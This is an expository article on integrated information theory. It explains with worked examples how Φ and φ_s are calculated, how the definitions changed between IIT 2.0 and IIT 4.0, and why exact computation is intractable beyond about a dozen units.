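# Intractability and non-uniqueness of integrated information measures

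## What integrated information is and how its value can fail to be settled

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with collaborators. It holds, roughly, that a physical system is conscious to the extent that it works as one thing, meaning that its present state constrains its own past and future in ways that its parts, taken separately, would not. This extent is a number, Φ (phi), which one could in principle calculate from a complete description of how the system's parts affect one another. IIT has strong supporters and strong critics, but whether Φ has a definite value is a separate question from whether the theory is true.

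Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) present the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from experience rather than from the brain, and list the features they think every conceivable experience has: it exists, it exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. They then turn each feature into a requirement that the underlying physical system must meet.

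Two of these requirements, unity and definiteness, call for a number. Unity comes in degrees, since some systems are easier to divide into independent parts than others. Definiteness requires a ranking, because a brain contains a vast number of overlapping groups of cells, many of them integrated to some extent, and IIT's exclusion postulate allows only one among overlapping groups to be a conscious entity. Behaviour can't be the basis for this ranking. For any discrete system with internal feedback, there is a system without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and IIT assigns the second system no integration. Albantakis and colleagues infer that a super-intelligent program running on purely feed-forward hardware would experience nothing, or nearly nothing.

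IIT identifies integrated information with the amount of experience a system has, and that amount is a fact about the system whether or not anyone measures it. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the quantity therefore "must be observer-independent and cannot be arbitrary". A little arbitrariness is harmless in most other measures; for example, an economist can change the formula for a price index without changing what anyone pays for groceries.

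### The copy pair

Two units, A and B, are enough to show how the calculation works. A *unit* is one of the discrete elements into which an analyst divides a system, and here each unit is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). In this system, called the copy pair, each unit takes at every tick the value the other had at the previous tick. The pair's *state* consists of both values, with A's first, so 10 means A is on and B is off.

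Every calculation in IIT starts from a *transition probability matrix* (TPM), a table that gives, for each present state, the probability of each next state. The copy pair has four states, so its TPM has four rows:

| Present state (A, B) | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All the entries are 0 or 1 because the pair is deterministic; a noisy system would have fractions. Each row describes an intervention in which an experimenter puts the units into one state and notes what follows. The rows cover every state, including those the system would never reach if left alone. A copy pair that starts in 11 stays there forever, but its TPM still includes the rows for the other three states.

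The analyst tests how much a connection matters by *noising* it, which means replacing the receiving unit's real input with a random one. If the pair is in state 10, its next state is certain to be 01. Noising the connection from B to A makes A's next state random while B still copies A, so the row for 10 splits evenly between 01 and 11. The probability of 01 drops from 1 to ½, and noising both connections lowers it to ¼.

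A *partition* divides the system into parts and replaces the signals between them with noise, in one direction or both. IIT 4.0 scores the effect by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the intact probability to the noised probability, then multiplying by the intact probability. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit. Noising one connection of the copy pair therefore gives a score of 1 ibit, and noising both gives 2.

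A system is only as unified as its weakest division, so its integrated information is measured across the *minimum information partition* (MIP), the partition that makes the least difference. Comparing raw losses would favor cuts that separate one unit from a large system, because they sever few connections and tend to do little damage, even when the system clearly divides near the middle. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the largest loss that the same cut could cause in any system of that size, which equals the number of possible connections it severs. For the copy pair, this gives 1/1 for noising either connection alone and 2/2 for noising both, so all the partitions tie. The published rule breaks such ties by taking the partition with the largest loss before the division, so the value for the copy pair is 2 ibits, not 1.

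### From a candidate set to Φ

The full procedure begins with a *candidate*, which can be any set of units. The analyst treats the units outside it as *background conditions*, making them causally inert so that only the candidate's effects on itself count. The candidates in the copy pair are A alone, B alone, and the two together.

For each candidate, the analyst finds the past state and the future state that its present state specifies most strongly. For the pair in 10, both are 01. The analyst then calculates the loss each partition causes for the past state and for the future state, and takes the smaller loss as the partition's score. The score of the MIP is the candidate's *system integrated information*, φ_s. The pair has φ_s = 2. A alone and B alone each have φ_s = 0, because the next state of each depends only on the other.

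Next the analyst compares candidate sets of units. A *complex* is a set whose φ_s exceeds that of every set overlapping it, and only a complex counts as a conscious entity. The copy pair is a complex, but a larger set may not be. In one of the six-unit networks that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, the whole network has φ_s = 0.15, while a set of four of its units has 0.27. The four units therefore form a complex, but the whole network does not, however integrated it looks from outside.

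The analyst then looks inside the complex. Each set of units within it, in its current state, is a possible *mechanism*, and the units whose past or future state it constrains are its *purview*. The analyst keeps the purview that the mechanism constrains most irreducibly, once for the cause and once for the effect. If both constraints survive every partition, and both agree with the past and future state of the complex as a whole, the mechanism with its cause and effect is a *distinction*. The copy pair in state 10 has two distinctions, each carrying 1 ibit. Because A is on, B must have been on one tick ago and will be on one tick from now. Because B is off, A must have been off one tick ago and will be off one tick from now. The two units acting jointly add no third distinction, because their separate constraints already account for everything they do together.

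*Relations* are overlaps among these causes and effects, where the same unit is in the same state. An overlap can bind several distinctions or bind one distinction's cause to its effect. A's distinction concerns only unit B and B's concerns only unit A, so the two distinctions don't overlap. But A's cause and effect are both "B on", and B's are both "A off", so each distinction has one relation of 1 ibit between its cause and its effect.

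The last step is to add up the integrated information of all distinctions and relations. This sum is Φ in IIT 4.0, so the copy pair has Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits.

φ_s and Φ are different quantities, though people often conflate them when they talk about "the phi of a system". φ_s determines whether a set of units is a conscious entity, and Φ measures how much consciousness that entity has. A large value of one does not imply a large value of the other. Albantakis and colleagues show this most clearly with three small networks that all do the job of an electronic tollbooth, counting eight coins and then opening a gate. Each has three binary units and steps through eight internal states in the same cyclic order, but the wiring differs. Two of the networks have the same φ_s, 2 ibits, but Φ is 21.01 for one and 3.64 for the other. The third has φ_s = 0, so it is not a conscious entity and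 instead breaks up into three tiny ones.

φ_s and Φ also differ in larger systems. In a ring of six slightly noisy units, each copying its neighbour, φ_s is 1.74 and Φ is 7.65. Adding more units to the ring would not change φ_s. Six units in a denser arrangement, where each unit has its own pattern of connections, have a Φ of 11,452. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, calls the two quantities largely independent and has to use separate proofs for them.

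What Φ measures is open to argument. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is defined for a single moment, and they doubt that one such value can represent a person's overall level of consciousness. They would rather track several quantities over time. This dispute over interpretation presupposes that Φ has a value to interpret.

### Four ways for the value to be unsettled

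The common complaint that nobody can compute Phi combines at least four different problems. They have different remedies, and a faster computer would help with only one of them.

That difficulty is the amount of computation required. The procedure contains nested searches over candidate sets, the partitions of each set, and mechanisms and their purviews. A real system's *grain*, the choice of units, time step and unit states at which to describe it, is also not given in advance, so in principle the analyst must repeat the whole procedure at every grain and keep the one with the highest φ_s. Albantakis and colleagues concede that a full analysis is feasible only for idealised systems of a few units, and Mayeux puts the practical limit at roughly a dozen. These limits don't make the value itself doubtful. Mathematicians can prove things about quantities they cannot calculate, and an *approximation*,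 an estimate whose error has a known bound, would often be good enough. If computation were the only difficulty, every system would have a definite amount of consciousness, though for nearly all systems nobody would know the amount.

A definition can also give several values. IIT 4.0 repeatedly selects the best or worst of many options, and sometimes options tie. The partitions of the copy pair tie in this way, and a stated rule resolves the tie. Ties among purviews are more troublesome because different purviews overlap differently and so produce different relations. Mayeux notes that Φ can then depend on which of the tied purviews one picks, and by convention he reports the largest value that any choice yields. A different convention might report the smallest value or the whole range. When tied options lead to different totals, the amount of consciousness reported is only as well founded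 as the rule for choosing among them. Albantakis and colleagues offer a general principle for such cases (what exists is what exists the most), but they also list how to resolve ties among the choices still open to further evaluation.

The procedure can also give no value at all, which is worse than giving several. It requires a TPM, which exists only if the system is *Markovian*, meaning that its present state alone fixes the probabilities of its next state. The copy pair is Markovian, but A is not when described by an observer who can record A and doesn't know that B exists. A's next state is B's present state, which was A's state one tick ago. If the pair started in 11, the observer finds that "on" always follows "on", but if it started in 10, "off" always follows "on". The probability that A stays on therefore has no single correct value, so A has no TPM under that description.

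Barrett and colleagues argue that brains are in this position under the descriptions that modellers typically use. Because IIT requires a comparison across all grains, they hold that one grain with memory is enough to leave the value undefined. Continuous quantities, such as the voltage across a cell membrane, raise a separate difficulty for them, because the calculation treats all states as equally likely beforehand and no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded continuous range. A defender can reply that nature may be discrete and free of memory at the finest grain. Albantakis and colleagues assume a finite set of elementary units, though they ask whether current physics permits it. If the value is undefined, neither more computing power nor approximation helps, because there is no value to estimate. The system's amount of consciousness would then be undefined rather than zero.

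Finally, the name "integrated information" covers more than one definition. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) set out IIT 3.0. The preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) explains that Φ in that version reflected only the distinctions that the minimum partition disturbs and left out relations, whereas the present Φ adds up all the distinctions and relations. Other researchers have devised measures for recorded data. These are *proxies*, quantities expected to rise and fall with the target but not guaranteed to be near it. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which Mediano and colleagues ran several such measures on simple simulated systems and found that they often moved in opposite directions under the same parameter change.

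These definitions would still disagree even if each were quick to compute, free of ties and defined everywhere. An independent reason to prefer one definition could settle the disagreement. Albantakis and colleagues believe they have part of such a reason, because they say the measure of difference underlying IIT 4.0 is the only one with three properties that their postulates require. If there is no such reason, two people could assign the same system different amounts of consciousness, or rank two systems in opposite orders, without either being mistaken.

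## How the definition changed from IIT 2.0 to IIT 4.0

Since 2008, Tononi and his collaborators, who developed IIT, have published four measures of how integrated a system is in a given state, each meant to replace the one before. The copy pair scores 2 on the first, 1 on the second, 2 on the third and 0 on the fourth. Some of these differences only reflect a change of scale, but others change which systems the theory counts as conscious.

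An earlier version, IIT 1.0, introduced the main ideas. Oizumi and colleagues explain that it covered only stationary systems, whose statistics stay the same over time, so it gave no value for a system in a particular state.

### IIT 2.0

David Balduzzi and Tononi set out IIT 2.0 in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008). Their measure concerns only the past. An analyst who knows the present state of a whole system can infer something about its previous state. An analyst who knows only the present state of each part, and who treats the signals between parts as noise, can usually infer less. Balduzzi and Tononi measured the gap with *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

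φ = Σ p(x) · log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over the possible previous states x. Here p(x) is the probability of x given the present state of the whole, if all previous states were equally likely beforehand, and q(x) is the product of the corresponding probabilities calculated for each part separately. The system's φ is the value of this sum for its minimum information partition.

If the copy pair is in state 10, its previous state must have been 01, so p(01) = 1. A copied B, so A's present value carries no information about A's past, and the same goes for B. When each part is considered separately, each of its past values has probability ½, so q(01) = ½ × ½ = ¼. The result is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

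A one-way signal is enough for a positive value. Suppose that B copies A, while A doesn't depend on B and takes a random value at every tick. B's present value then identifies A's past value. This information is lost when each part is considered separately, so the formula gives 1 bit.

### IIT 3.0

Oizumi and colleagues replaced nearly every part of this formula. They held that a mechanism contributes to consciousness only through "differences that make a difference" within the system, so it must constrain what comes next as well as what came before. The analyst scores each side and keeps the smaller score:

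φ = min(φ_cause, φ_effect)

They also cut connections in one direction at a time. In the one-way pair, cutting the unused direction, from B to A, changes nothing, so the pair's value drops from 1 bit to 0. Every purely feed-forward system has a cut like this, so IIT assigns such systems no integration.

They replaced relative entropy, which does not account for how similar two states are, with the *earth mover's distance*. This measure treats a probability distribution as heaps of earth, one for each state, and finds the least work needed to turn one set of heaps into another. The work is the amount of earth moved times the distance, and the distance between two states is the number of units in which they differ.

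The largest change was in what they compared. Experience has structure, on their account, so they compared whole structures of causes and effects. A mechanism with its most irreducible cause and effect is a *concept*, the forerunner of the distinction in IIT 4.0. If C is the collection of concepts in the intact system and C_MIP the collection that survives the minimum partition, then

Φ = D(C, C_MIP)

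where D extends the earth mover's distance to concepts. When a cut destroys a concept, the cost is the concept's φ times its distance from a "null" concept that constrains nothing. In IIT 3.0 this one number both selects the complex and measures how much consciousness it has.

The copy pair has two concepts, one for each unit. A's state fixes B's past and future values. Without A, each value of B would have probability ½. Turning the certain distribution into this uniform one means moving half the probability a distance of 1, so the concept's cause and effect each score ½. Cutting the connection from A to B removes A's effect and B's cause. A concept needs both a cause and an effect, so this one cut destroys both concepts. Each concept has φ = ½ and lies at distance ½ + ½ = 1 from the null concept, so Φ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

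*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (Hanson and Walker, 2023) lists the same value, 1.0, for this system, which it calls the photodiode. This is the only system in the paper's collection with a single IIT 3.0 value, because ties affect all the others. The fall from 2 to 1 comes from the change of scale and does not indicate that the pair has become less integrated. Full knowledge of a binary unit counts as 1 bit of relative entropy but only ½ on the new scale.

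### IIT 4.0

The 2023 version replaced the distance again, this time with the *intrinsic difference*:

ID(p, q) = max over x of p(x) · log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The measure has the same terms as relative entropy, but it takes the largest term instead of their sum. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, link this choice to the requirement that experience be specific. A system must specify one cause state and one effect state, and under IIT's principle of maximal existence these are the states for which the measure is greatest. The factor p(x) lowers the value when a system spreads its probability over many outcomes.

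For a system in state s with specified effect state e, the loss under a partition θ is

φ_e(θ) = p(e | s) · log₂ [p(e | s) / p_θ(e | s)]

where p_θ is the probability after noising the severed connections. The cause side has the same form, except that the weight in front is the probability of the cause state given the present one, while the ratio compares probabilities of the present state given that cause. The analyst then finds the minimum partition and φ_s by the steps described earlier.

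Φ became a separate quantity, with φ_d for each distinction and φ_r for each relation:

Φ = Σ φ_d + Σ φ_r

This formula does not include a system partition. IIT 4.0 replaces the copy pair's IIT 3.0 score of 1 with two values, a Φ of 4 ibits and a φ_s of 2 ibits.

Adding noise to the copy pair shows where the 2 comes from. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, analyses rings of units that each copy their neighbour correctly with probability η (eta), and the copy pair is the smallest such ring. Intact, it enters its specified next state with probability η². A severed connection contributes ½ in place of η. The three possible cuts compare as follows:

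| Connections cut | Probability after the cut | Loss | Possible connections severed | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | η/2 | η² log₂(2η) | 1 | η² log₂(2η) |
| B to A | η/2 | η² log₂(2η) | 1 | η² log₂(2η) |
| Both | ¼ | 2η² log₂(2η) | 2 | η² log₂(2η) |

The one-way and two-way cuts therefore tie after normalisation at every noise level. As in the noiseless case, the tie rule selects the two-way cut, which gives φ_s = 2η² log₂(2η), or 2 ibits when η = 1.

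Tanabe checked his results in PyPhi, the open-source program that most researchers use to compute IIT's quantities. At η = 0.75 the program gives 0.658 ibits, which matches the formula. He ran it with a later rule that adds a requirement, but that requirement doesn't affect the pair below about η = 0.77, so the check holds for the 2023 definition in that range.

### The requirement of alternatives

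Mayner and colleagues introduced the additional requirement. They consider a single unit that copies its own state perfectly and is now on. An experimenter can set the unit to 0 and to 1, see that it keeps either value, and conclude that its state makes a difference. But without intervention, the unit was always on and always will be. It has no alternatives, so in their view it makes no difference to itself.

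They call what the 2023 definition measured *intrinsic specification*, the extent to which the present state raises the probability of one particular outcome. To this they add *intrinsic differentiation*, the extent to which other outcomes remain open. For the effect state e, with p its probability given the present state and q its average probability over all present states:

specification = p · log₂(p/q)

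differentiation = −log₂ p

The cause side is analogous. *Intrinsic information*, written ii, is the smallest of these quantities over both sides, and the new definition caps φ_s with it:

φ_s = min(φ_c, φ_e, ii)

Taking the minimum follows another of IIT's principles, that nothing exists more than the least it exists. The revised definition still depends partly on what an experimenter could do, because q averages over every state that someone could impose on the system.

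Differentiation is zero when the outcome is certain, and specification is zero when it is random. If the self-copying unit keeps its state with probability p, φ_s peaks at 0.427 ibits when p is 0.744. Under the 2023 formula it would peak at 1 ibit when p = 1. The cap also lowers the maximum by more in larger systems. Mayner and colleagues consider a system of n units that enters one state with probability p and is equally likely to enter any of the others. Intrinsic information could reach n ibits without the cap, but with it their formulas give a maximum of 1 ibit for 3 units, 2 ibits for 10 and 3 ibits for 27.

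For the noisy copy pair, Tanabe obtains

φ_s = min[2η² log₂(2η), −2 log₂ η]

which peaks at 0.747 ibits when η is about 0.772 and falls to 0 when η = 1. PyPhi agreed at all 101 values of η that he tried between 0.5 and 1. The original, deterministic copy pair is therefore no longer a complex. Neither A nor B is a complex alone, so the theory now finds no conscious entity there, and the 4 ibits of Φ don't measure anyone's experience.

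The same applies to any system that is deterministic at the grain of analysis. Mayeux proved that an infinite family of deterministic networks are complexes under the 2023 definition, with φ_s above 4, and the revision sets all of those values to 0. Adding slight noise raises the revised value only a little. If the units in the six-unit ring with φ_s = 1.74 are all equally reliable, Tanabe's formula for rings implies that each copies correctly about 98 per cent of the time, and the revised φ_s is then about 0.16. The formula also shows that, under the 2023 rule, φ_s is the same for rings of any size only when copying is perfect, and falls gradually with ring length when there is noise.

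Some deterministic systems with φ_s = 0 at their finest grain could have a positive value at a coarser one. The journal version, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026), stresses that differentiation isn't the same as randomness in the underlying dynamics. Many detailed states can correspond to one coarse state, so a coarse description can leave several outcomes open even when a detailed description allows only one.

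### Changes of scale and changes of order

The noisy copy pair is simple enough to calculate under all four definitions. IIT 2.0 gives 2[1 − h(η)], where h is the entropy of a coin with bias η, and IIT 3.0 gives (2η − 1)².

| Reliability η | IIT 2.0, φ (bits) | IIT 3.0, Φ | IIT 4.0 (2023), φ_s (ibits) | Revised φ_s (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
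| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.64 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Up to 2023, the changes altered only the scale for this family. More reliable copying always meant more integration, and pure noise always meant none. The revision reverses part of that order, ranking a pair that copies correctly three times out of four above one that always copies correctly.

In general, though, even replacing one distance with another can reverse a ranking. Suppose one mechanism guarantees that two units have the same value, without favouring either value, and another makes a single unit 90 per cent likely to be on. Compared with complete ignorance, the first constraint scores 1 bit of relative entropy and the second 0.53. The earth mover's distance puts them in the same order, with 0.5 and 0.4. The intrinsic difference reverses the order, with 0.5 and 0.76, because the first constraint divides its probability between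 two outcomes. IIT 3.0, which uses the earth mover's distance, and IIT 4.0, which uses the intrinsic difference, therefore rank the constraints differently, so no conversion factor could reconcile their values.

All three distances are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so changing the distance can't by itself turn zero into a positive value. Other changes to the definition can move a system between zero and a positive value. One-way cuts reduced the value to zero for feed-forward systems, and the requirement for alternatives did the same for deterministic ones. IIT 4.0 also assesses each cut only by its effect on the specified state, so a cut that leaves that state's probability unchanged is treated as having no effect, even if it changes the probabilities of other states.

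Exclusion selects the candidate with the highest φ_s among overlapping systems, so a change in how φ_s is defined can change which system exists according to the theory. Mayner and colleagues reanalyse a two-unit system that Marshall and colleagues published in 2024. Each unit works roughly as an AND gate, coming on with probability 1 − p if both units were on and with a probability of about p otherwise. An analyst can also treat the two as one larger unit that is on only when both are. At p = 0.05, the value used in 2024, the larger unit had the higher φ_s. Under the revised definition, it has the higher φ_s only when p lies between 0.096 and 0.5, so at 0.05 exclusion now selects the two separate units.

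The new requirement does not always change which units form a complex. Mayner and colleagues also reanalyze a six-unit network from the 2023 paper, in which a parameter K sets how deterministic the units are. The requirement lowers φ_s only when K exceeds about 2.84. The original analysis used K = 4, so the requirement lowers its φ_s, but the six units still form a complex.

*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) compares several versions across a much larger set of systems. The researchers simulated agents that learn to drive around a racetrack without touching the walls, using *active inference*, a method that treats perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error. Each agent has two wall sensors and an internal model of its surroundings with two, three or four binary nodes. The researchers ran 1,000 agents of each size for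 50,000 steps, measured integration every 1,000 steps, and used the second half of each run for their correlations.

They calculated Φ from IIT 3.0, both φ_s and Φ from the 2023 version of IIT 4.0, and a measure of their own in the style of IIT 2.0. The IIT 3.0 value and φ_s each correlated with the IIT 4.0 Φ, although their scales differed enormously. The correlations with their own measure were weaker. They also tested whether each quantity tracked the agents' momentary prediction error. The correlations were between 0 and −0.3 for Φ in IIT 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for Φ in IIT 4.0, and near 0 for φ_s.

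Langer and colleagues find even weak agreement between the versions surprising, given how different the formulas are, and take it as evidence of some consistency in the theory. That seems fair for small, noisy networks that all learned the same task, but two measures can correlate positively and still rank many pairs of networks in opposite order. The experiment is also of little use for judging the change from IIT 2.0 to IIT 3.0, because its IIT 2.0-style measure averages over states, while the 2008 formula applies to one state at a time.

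The critics take the repeated changes as a sign that the axioms don't determine the mathematics. Hanson and Walker argue that the choice between the earth mover's distance and relative entropy is hard to link to any difference in what a subject would experience. Langer and colleagues, who are not arguing against the theory, observe that the calculations have changed considerably while the axioms have stayed largely the same.

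Mayner and colleagues describe the successive definitions as attempts to strengthen the link between axioms and mathematics. Their revision isn't simply a patch for an awkward result, since by their account the 2008 and 2014 papers already required individual units to have alternative states available. Yet the 2023 definition, built from essentially the same axioms, gave its highest score to the copy pair with no alternatives. The pair's φ_s was 2 under that definition and is 0 under the revised one, so anyone who believed in 2023 that the axioms settle its value would now have to change their answer.

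## Why exact computation stops at about a dozen units

The published definitions give different values for the copy pair, but each can be calculated by hand. The same kind of calculation can take a powerful computer months for ten units and is infeasible for thirty. The time grows so quickly because the definitions require repeated searches for the best or worst option among sets of units, and each added unit at least doubles the number of sets.

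### Counting the searches

In IIT 4.0, the analyst finds the complex before working out its structure, as Marshall, Findlay and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025). Finding the complex means comparing candidate sets of units. Each unit is either in a set or out of it, so n units give 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty candidates, or three for the two-unit copy pair.

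For each candidate, the analyst tries every partition. IIT 4.0 allows any number of parts, and the number of ways to divide a set into parts grows faster than any exponential. Five units can be divided in 51 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. Each division also has several versions, depending on the direction of the noise.

Inside the complex, every set of units is a possible mechanism and a possible purview, so the copy pair has 3 × 3 = 9 mechanism–purview pairs. To test whether a pair is irreducible, the analyst splits the mechanism and the purview together, so that each part of the mechanism constrains only its own part of the purview. A mechanism of m units and a purview of p units can be split in two in 2^(m+p−1) − 1 ways, which gives a total of 23 splits for the copy pair's nine mechanism–purview pairs. Each added unit multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number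 of splits by about nine.

Relations are computed last. Any set of distinctions might overlap, and a complex of n units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, so the number of possible relations can reach 2 raised to roughly the power 2ⁿ.

| What the analyst must consider | 5 units | 10 units | 20 units | 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate sets (and possible mechanisms) | 31 | 1,023 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
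| Divisions of the whole system | 51 | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 8.5 × 10²³ |
| Divisions of all candidates together | 171 | 6.8 × 10⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Mechanism–purview pairs | 961 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Two-part splits of those pairs | 2.8 × 10⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Possible relations | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 9.0 × 10³⁰⁷ | over 10^300,000 | over 10^300,000,000 |

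Most of these figures understate the work. They leave out the direction of the noise and the need to examine every mechanism–purview pair twice, once for causes and once for effects. IIT 4.0 rules out some two-part splits but adds splits into three or more parts. Even by these figures, a machine testing a billion billion splits per second would need more than 600 years for the thirty-unit column.

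The relations in the last row don't have to be listed one by one, so they are less of an obstacle than their number suggests. If k distinctions all involve the same unit in the same state, every selection from those k is a relation, so they can be counted with a formula, as Mayeux does in his proofs. The row mainly explains why Φ can become so large.

IIT 3.0 required more computation because it compared whole collections of concepts, so the analyst had to recompute every concept after every cut of every candidate. Albantakis and colleagues returned to the order used in IIT 2.0, in which the analyst uses φ_s to select the complex before examining its mechanisms. The mechanism search then runs once per complex instead of once per cut.

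### Running times

In *PyPhi*, Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) report that their program for IIT 3.0 takes time proportional to n × 53ⁿ for n units, and they put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units. They timed it on rings of noisy majority gates, which are units that tend to switch on when most of their inputs are on. With 32 processor cores, a ring of three took about 1 second, a ring of five about 16 seconds, and a ring of seven about 2¾ hours.

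Each added unit multiplied the time by about 4 between three and five units, and by about 25 between five and seven. If the time grew only 13-fold per unit after that, a ring of ten would take about eight months on the same machine, and a ring of twelve more than a century. The limit of 10 to 12 units must therefore apply only to networks whose structure lets the program skip much of the search. Mayner and colleagues (2018) warn that times vary substantially from one network to another.

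The figure of 13 comes from Hanson and Walker's own count of the steps. A candidate of n units has about 2ⁿ one-way cuts. For each cut there are about 2ⁿ mechanisms, and for each mechanism about 3ⁿ ways to choose a purview and split it in two. The product is 12ⁿ, and summing over all the candidates in a system of m units gives 13^m. This count includes only splits of the purview. Splitting the mechanism as well would raise the base from 13 to 19, still far below 53.

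Hanson and Walker correctly say that the published timings agree with their formula to within a factor of ten, but they are wrong that the timings miss the 53ⁿ formula by 40 orders of magnitude. The gap is roughly three orders of magnitude, since from three to seven units 53ⁿ grows about 8 million-fold and the measured time grew about 10,000-fold. A gap in that direction isn't surprising, because 53ⁿ is an upper limit and the program takes shortcuts.

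The two formulas may not conflict, because they count different things. Hanson and Walker count comparisons between probability distributions and treat each as one step. In IIT 3.0, each comparison uses the earth mover's distance, which the PyPhi paper estimates can take n × 2³ⁿ operations for a purview of n units. If every comparison took that many operations, the base would rise from 13 to 69. PyPhi has a much faster method for effects, so a base between 13 and 69 is plausible, although neither paper derives 53.

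Whichever base is right, better hardware helps little. A computer a thousand times faster would add between two and three units if the base is 13, and fewer than two if it is 53. Checking fewer cuts helps only somewhat more. An optional PyPhi setting tries only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, which reduces the number for the seven-unit ring from more than a hundred to 14. The calculation still takes about 38 minutes, and the result is only an upper bound on Φ.

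The systems that researchers have evaluated are small. Hanson and Walker discuss a 2017 study of the yeast cell cycle, which analyzed a regulatory network of eight units. Their own survey followed every tied option and had to leave that network out. It covered ten systems with at most five units each, and they report that some three-unit systems have thousands of tied structures. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* gives IIT 3.0 values for 2,032 random networks in 61,224 states, but none of these networks has more than six units.

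No faster exact method appears to have raised the limit since. Mayeux still put it at roughly a dozen units in October 2026, and in late 2025 Marshall and colleagues treated practical methods for assessing machines as still to be developed. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, a 2026 paper on simulated neurons, still relies on PyPhi and checks its scripts on a system of three logic gates.

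The limit also restricts what researchers can learn from examples. In the random networks, mean Φ rose from 0.015 at three units to 0.386 at six, but extending this trend to larger networks isn't safe. Mayeux points out that two architectures can look almost the same at computable sizes even if their Φ grows at very different rates, because the structures that cause rapid growth don't fit in networks that small.

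### Why some people say a few dozen

People sometimes quote a limit of a few dozen units instead of a dozen, but they are probably referring to a more limited calculation than that of Φ. Computing only φ_s for one candidate of thirty units, using only divisions into two parts, involves about 540 million divisions, or 1.6 billion cuts with three choices of direction. An ordinary computer can work through that many for a sparsely connected network, where each cut is quick to evaluate. But the result doesn't show whether another candidate has a higher φ_s, and it includes no distinctions or relations.

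Measures designed for recorded data can handle even larger systems. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) rated fifteen measures for tractability on a scale from 0 to 2. Twelve received a 2, and only the IIT 3.0 measure received a 0.

Some of these measures don't require trying every division. A measure is *submodular* if adding a unit to a large set never raises the measure by more than adding it to a smaller set inside the large one. Mutual information, on which the IIT 1.0 measure was based, has this property. For submodular measures, an existing algorithm finds the best two-part division in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number of units. For thirty units, that means tens of thousands of steps instead of hundreds of millions. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017)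 applies this approach to mutual information and considers two other measures.

### A slow algorithm is not a hard problem

Having exponentially many possible divisions doesn't prove that a problem is hard. For submodular measures, the algorithm finds the best division without checking most of them. The table above counts the work the definition seems to require, and the PyPhi formula describes only one program, so neither rules out a faster method.

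Some shortcuts give exact results. If a network has two units with no chain of connections leading from one to the other, some one-way cut severs no connections, so the whole network has Φ = 0. PyPhi checks for this first, and the check is fast even for millions of units.

No one appears to have published a hardness proof for any version of IIT's measure, which would be needed to show that no fast method exists. Such a proof usually shows that a problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast solution to it would also give fast solutions to every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that those problems can't all be solved quickly.

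In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that even approximating an early form of Φ, which uses only two-part divisions, is NP-hard. He left the question as a challenge to readers. He thought calculating this Φ exactly is presumably as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-hard problem, but he considered that uninteresting because it would only reflect the known difficulty of calculating entropy. He also observed that the approximation problem belongs to a class called AM, which limits how hard it can be. For problems in this class, a checker who may use random numbers can verify an answer with the help of an all-powerful adviser.

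The answer also depends on how the system is described. Aaronson assumed a compact description, such as a circuit diagram. If each unit's rule can be an arbitrarily complicated circuit, finding out whether one unit can ever affect another may be NP-hard for reasons unrelated to integration. He therefore extended his conjecture to circuits in which each output depends on only a few inputs.

If the input is the full TPM, however, the computation counts as efficient in complexity theory, because its running time grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. The table has 2ⁿ rows, and 53 is less than 2⁶, so a running time of n × 53ⁿ is less than n times the sixth power of the number of rows. A proof that IIT 3.0's Φ, as PyPhi computes it, is NP-hard for such inputs would therefore mean that all the problems just mentioned have fast solutions. But the input itself is enormous. PyPhi's most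 compact table has n × 2ⁿ entries, or about 32 billion for thirty units. The argument doesn't carry over directly to IIT 4.0, because the number of its partitions into many parts grows faster than any fixed power of 2ⁿ.

*Is Consciousness Computable?* (2014) makes the stronger claim that no computable process can integrate information without loss. Its proof concerns an abstract function that merges its inputs completely, not Φ. For a finite system with a known TPM, computing Φ as officially defined takes a finite number of sums and comparisons, so a program would eventually finish.

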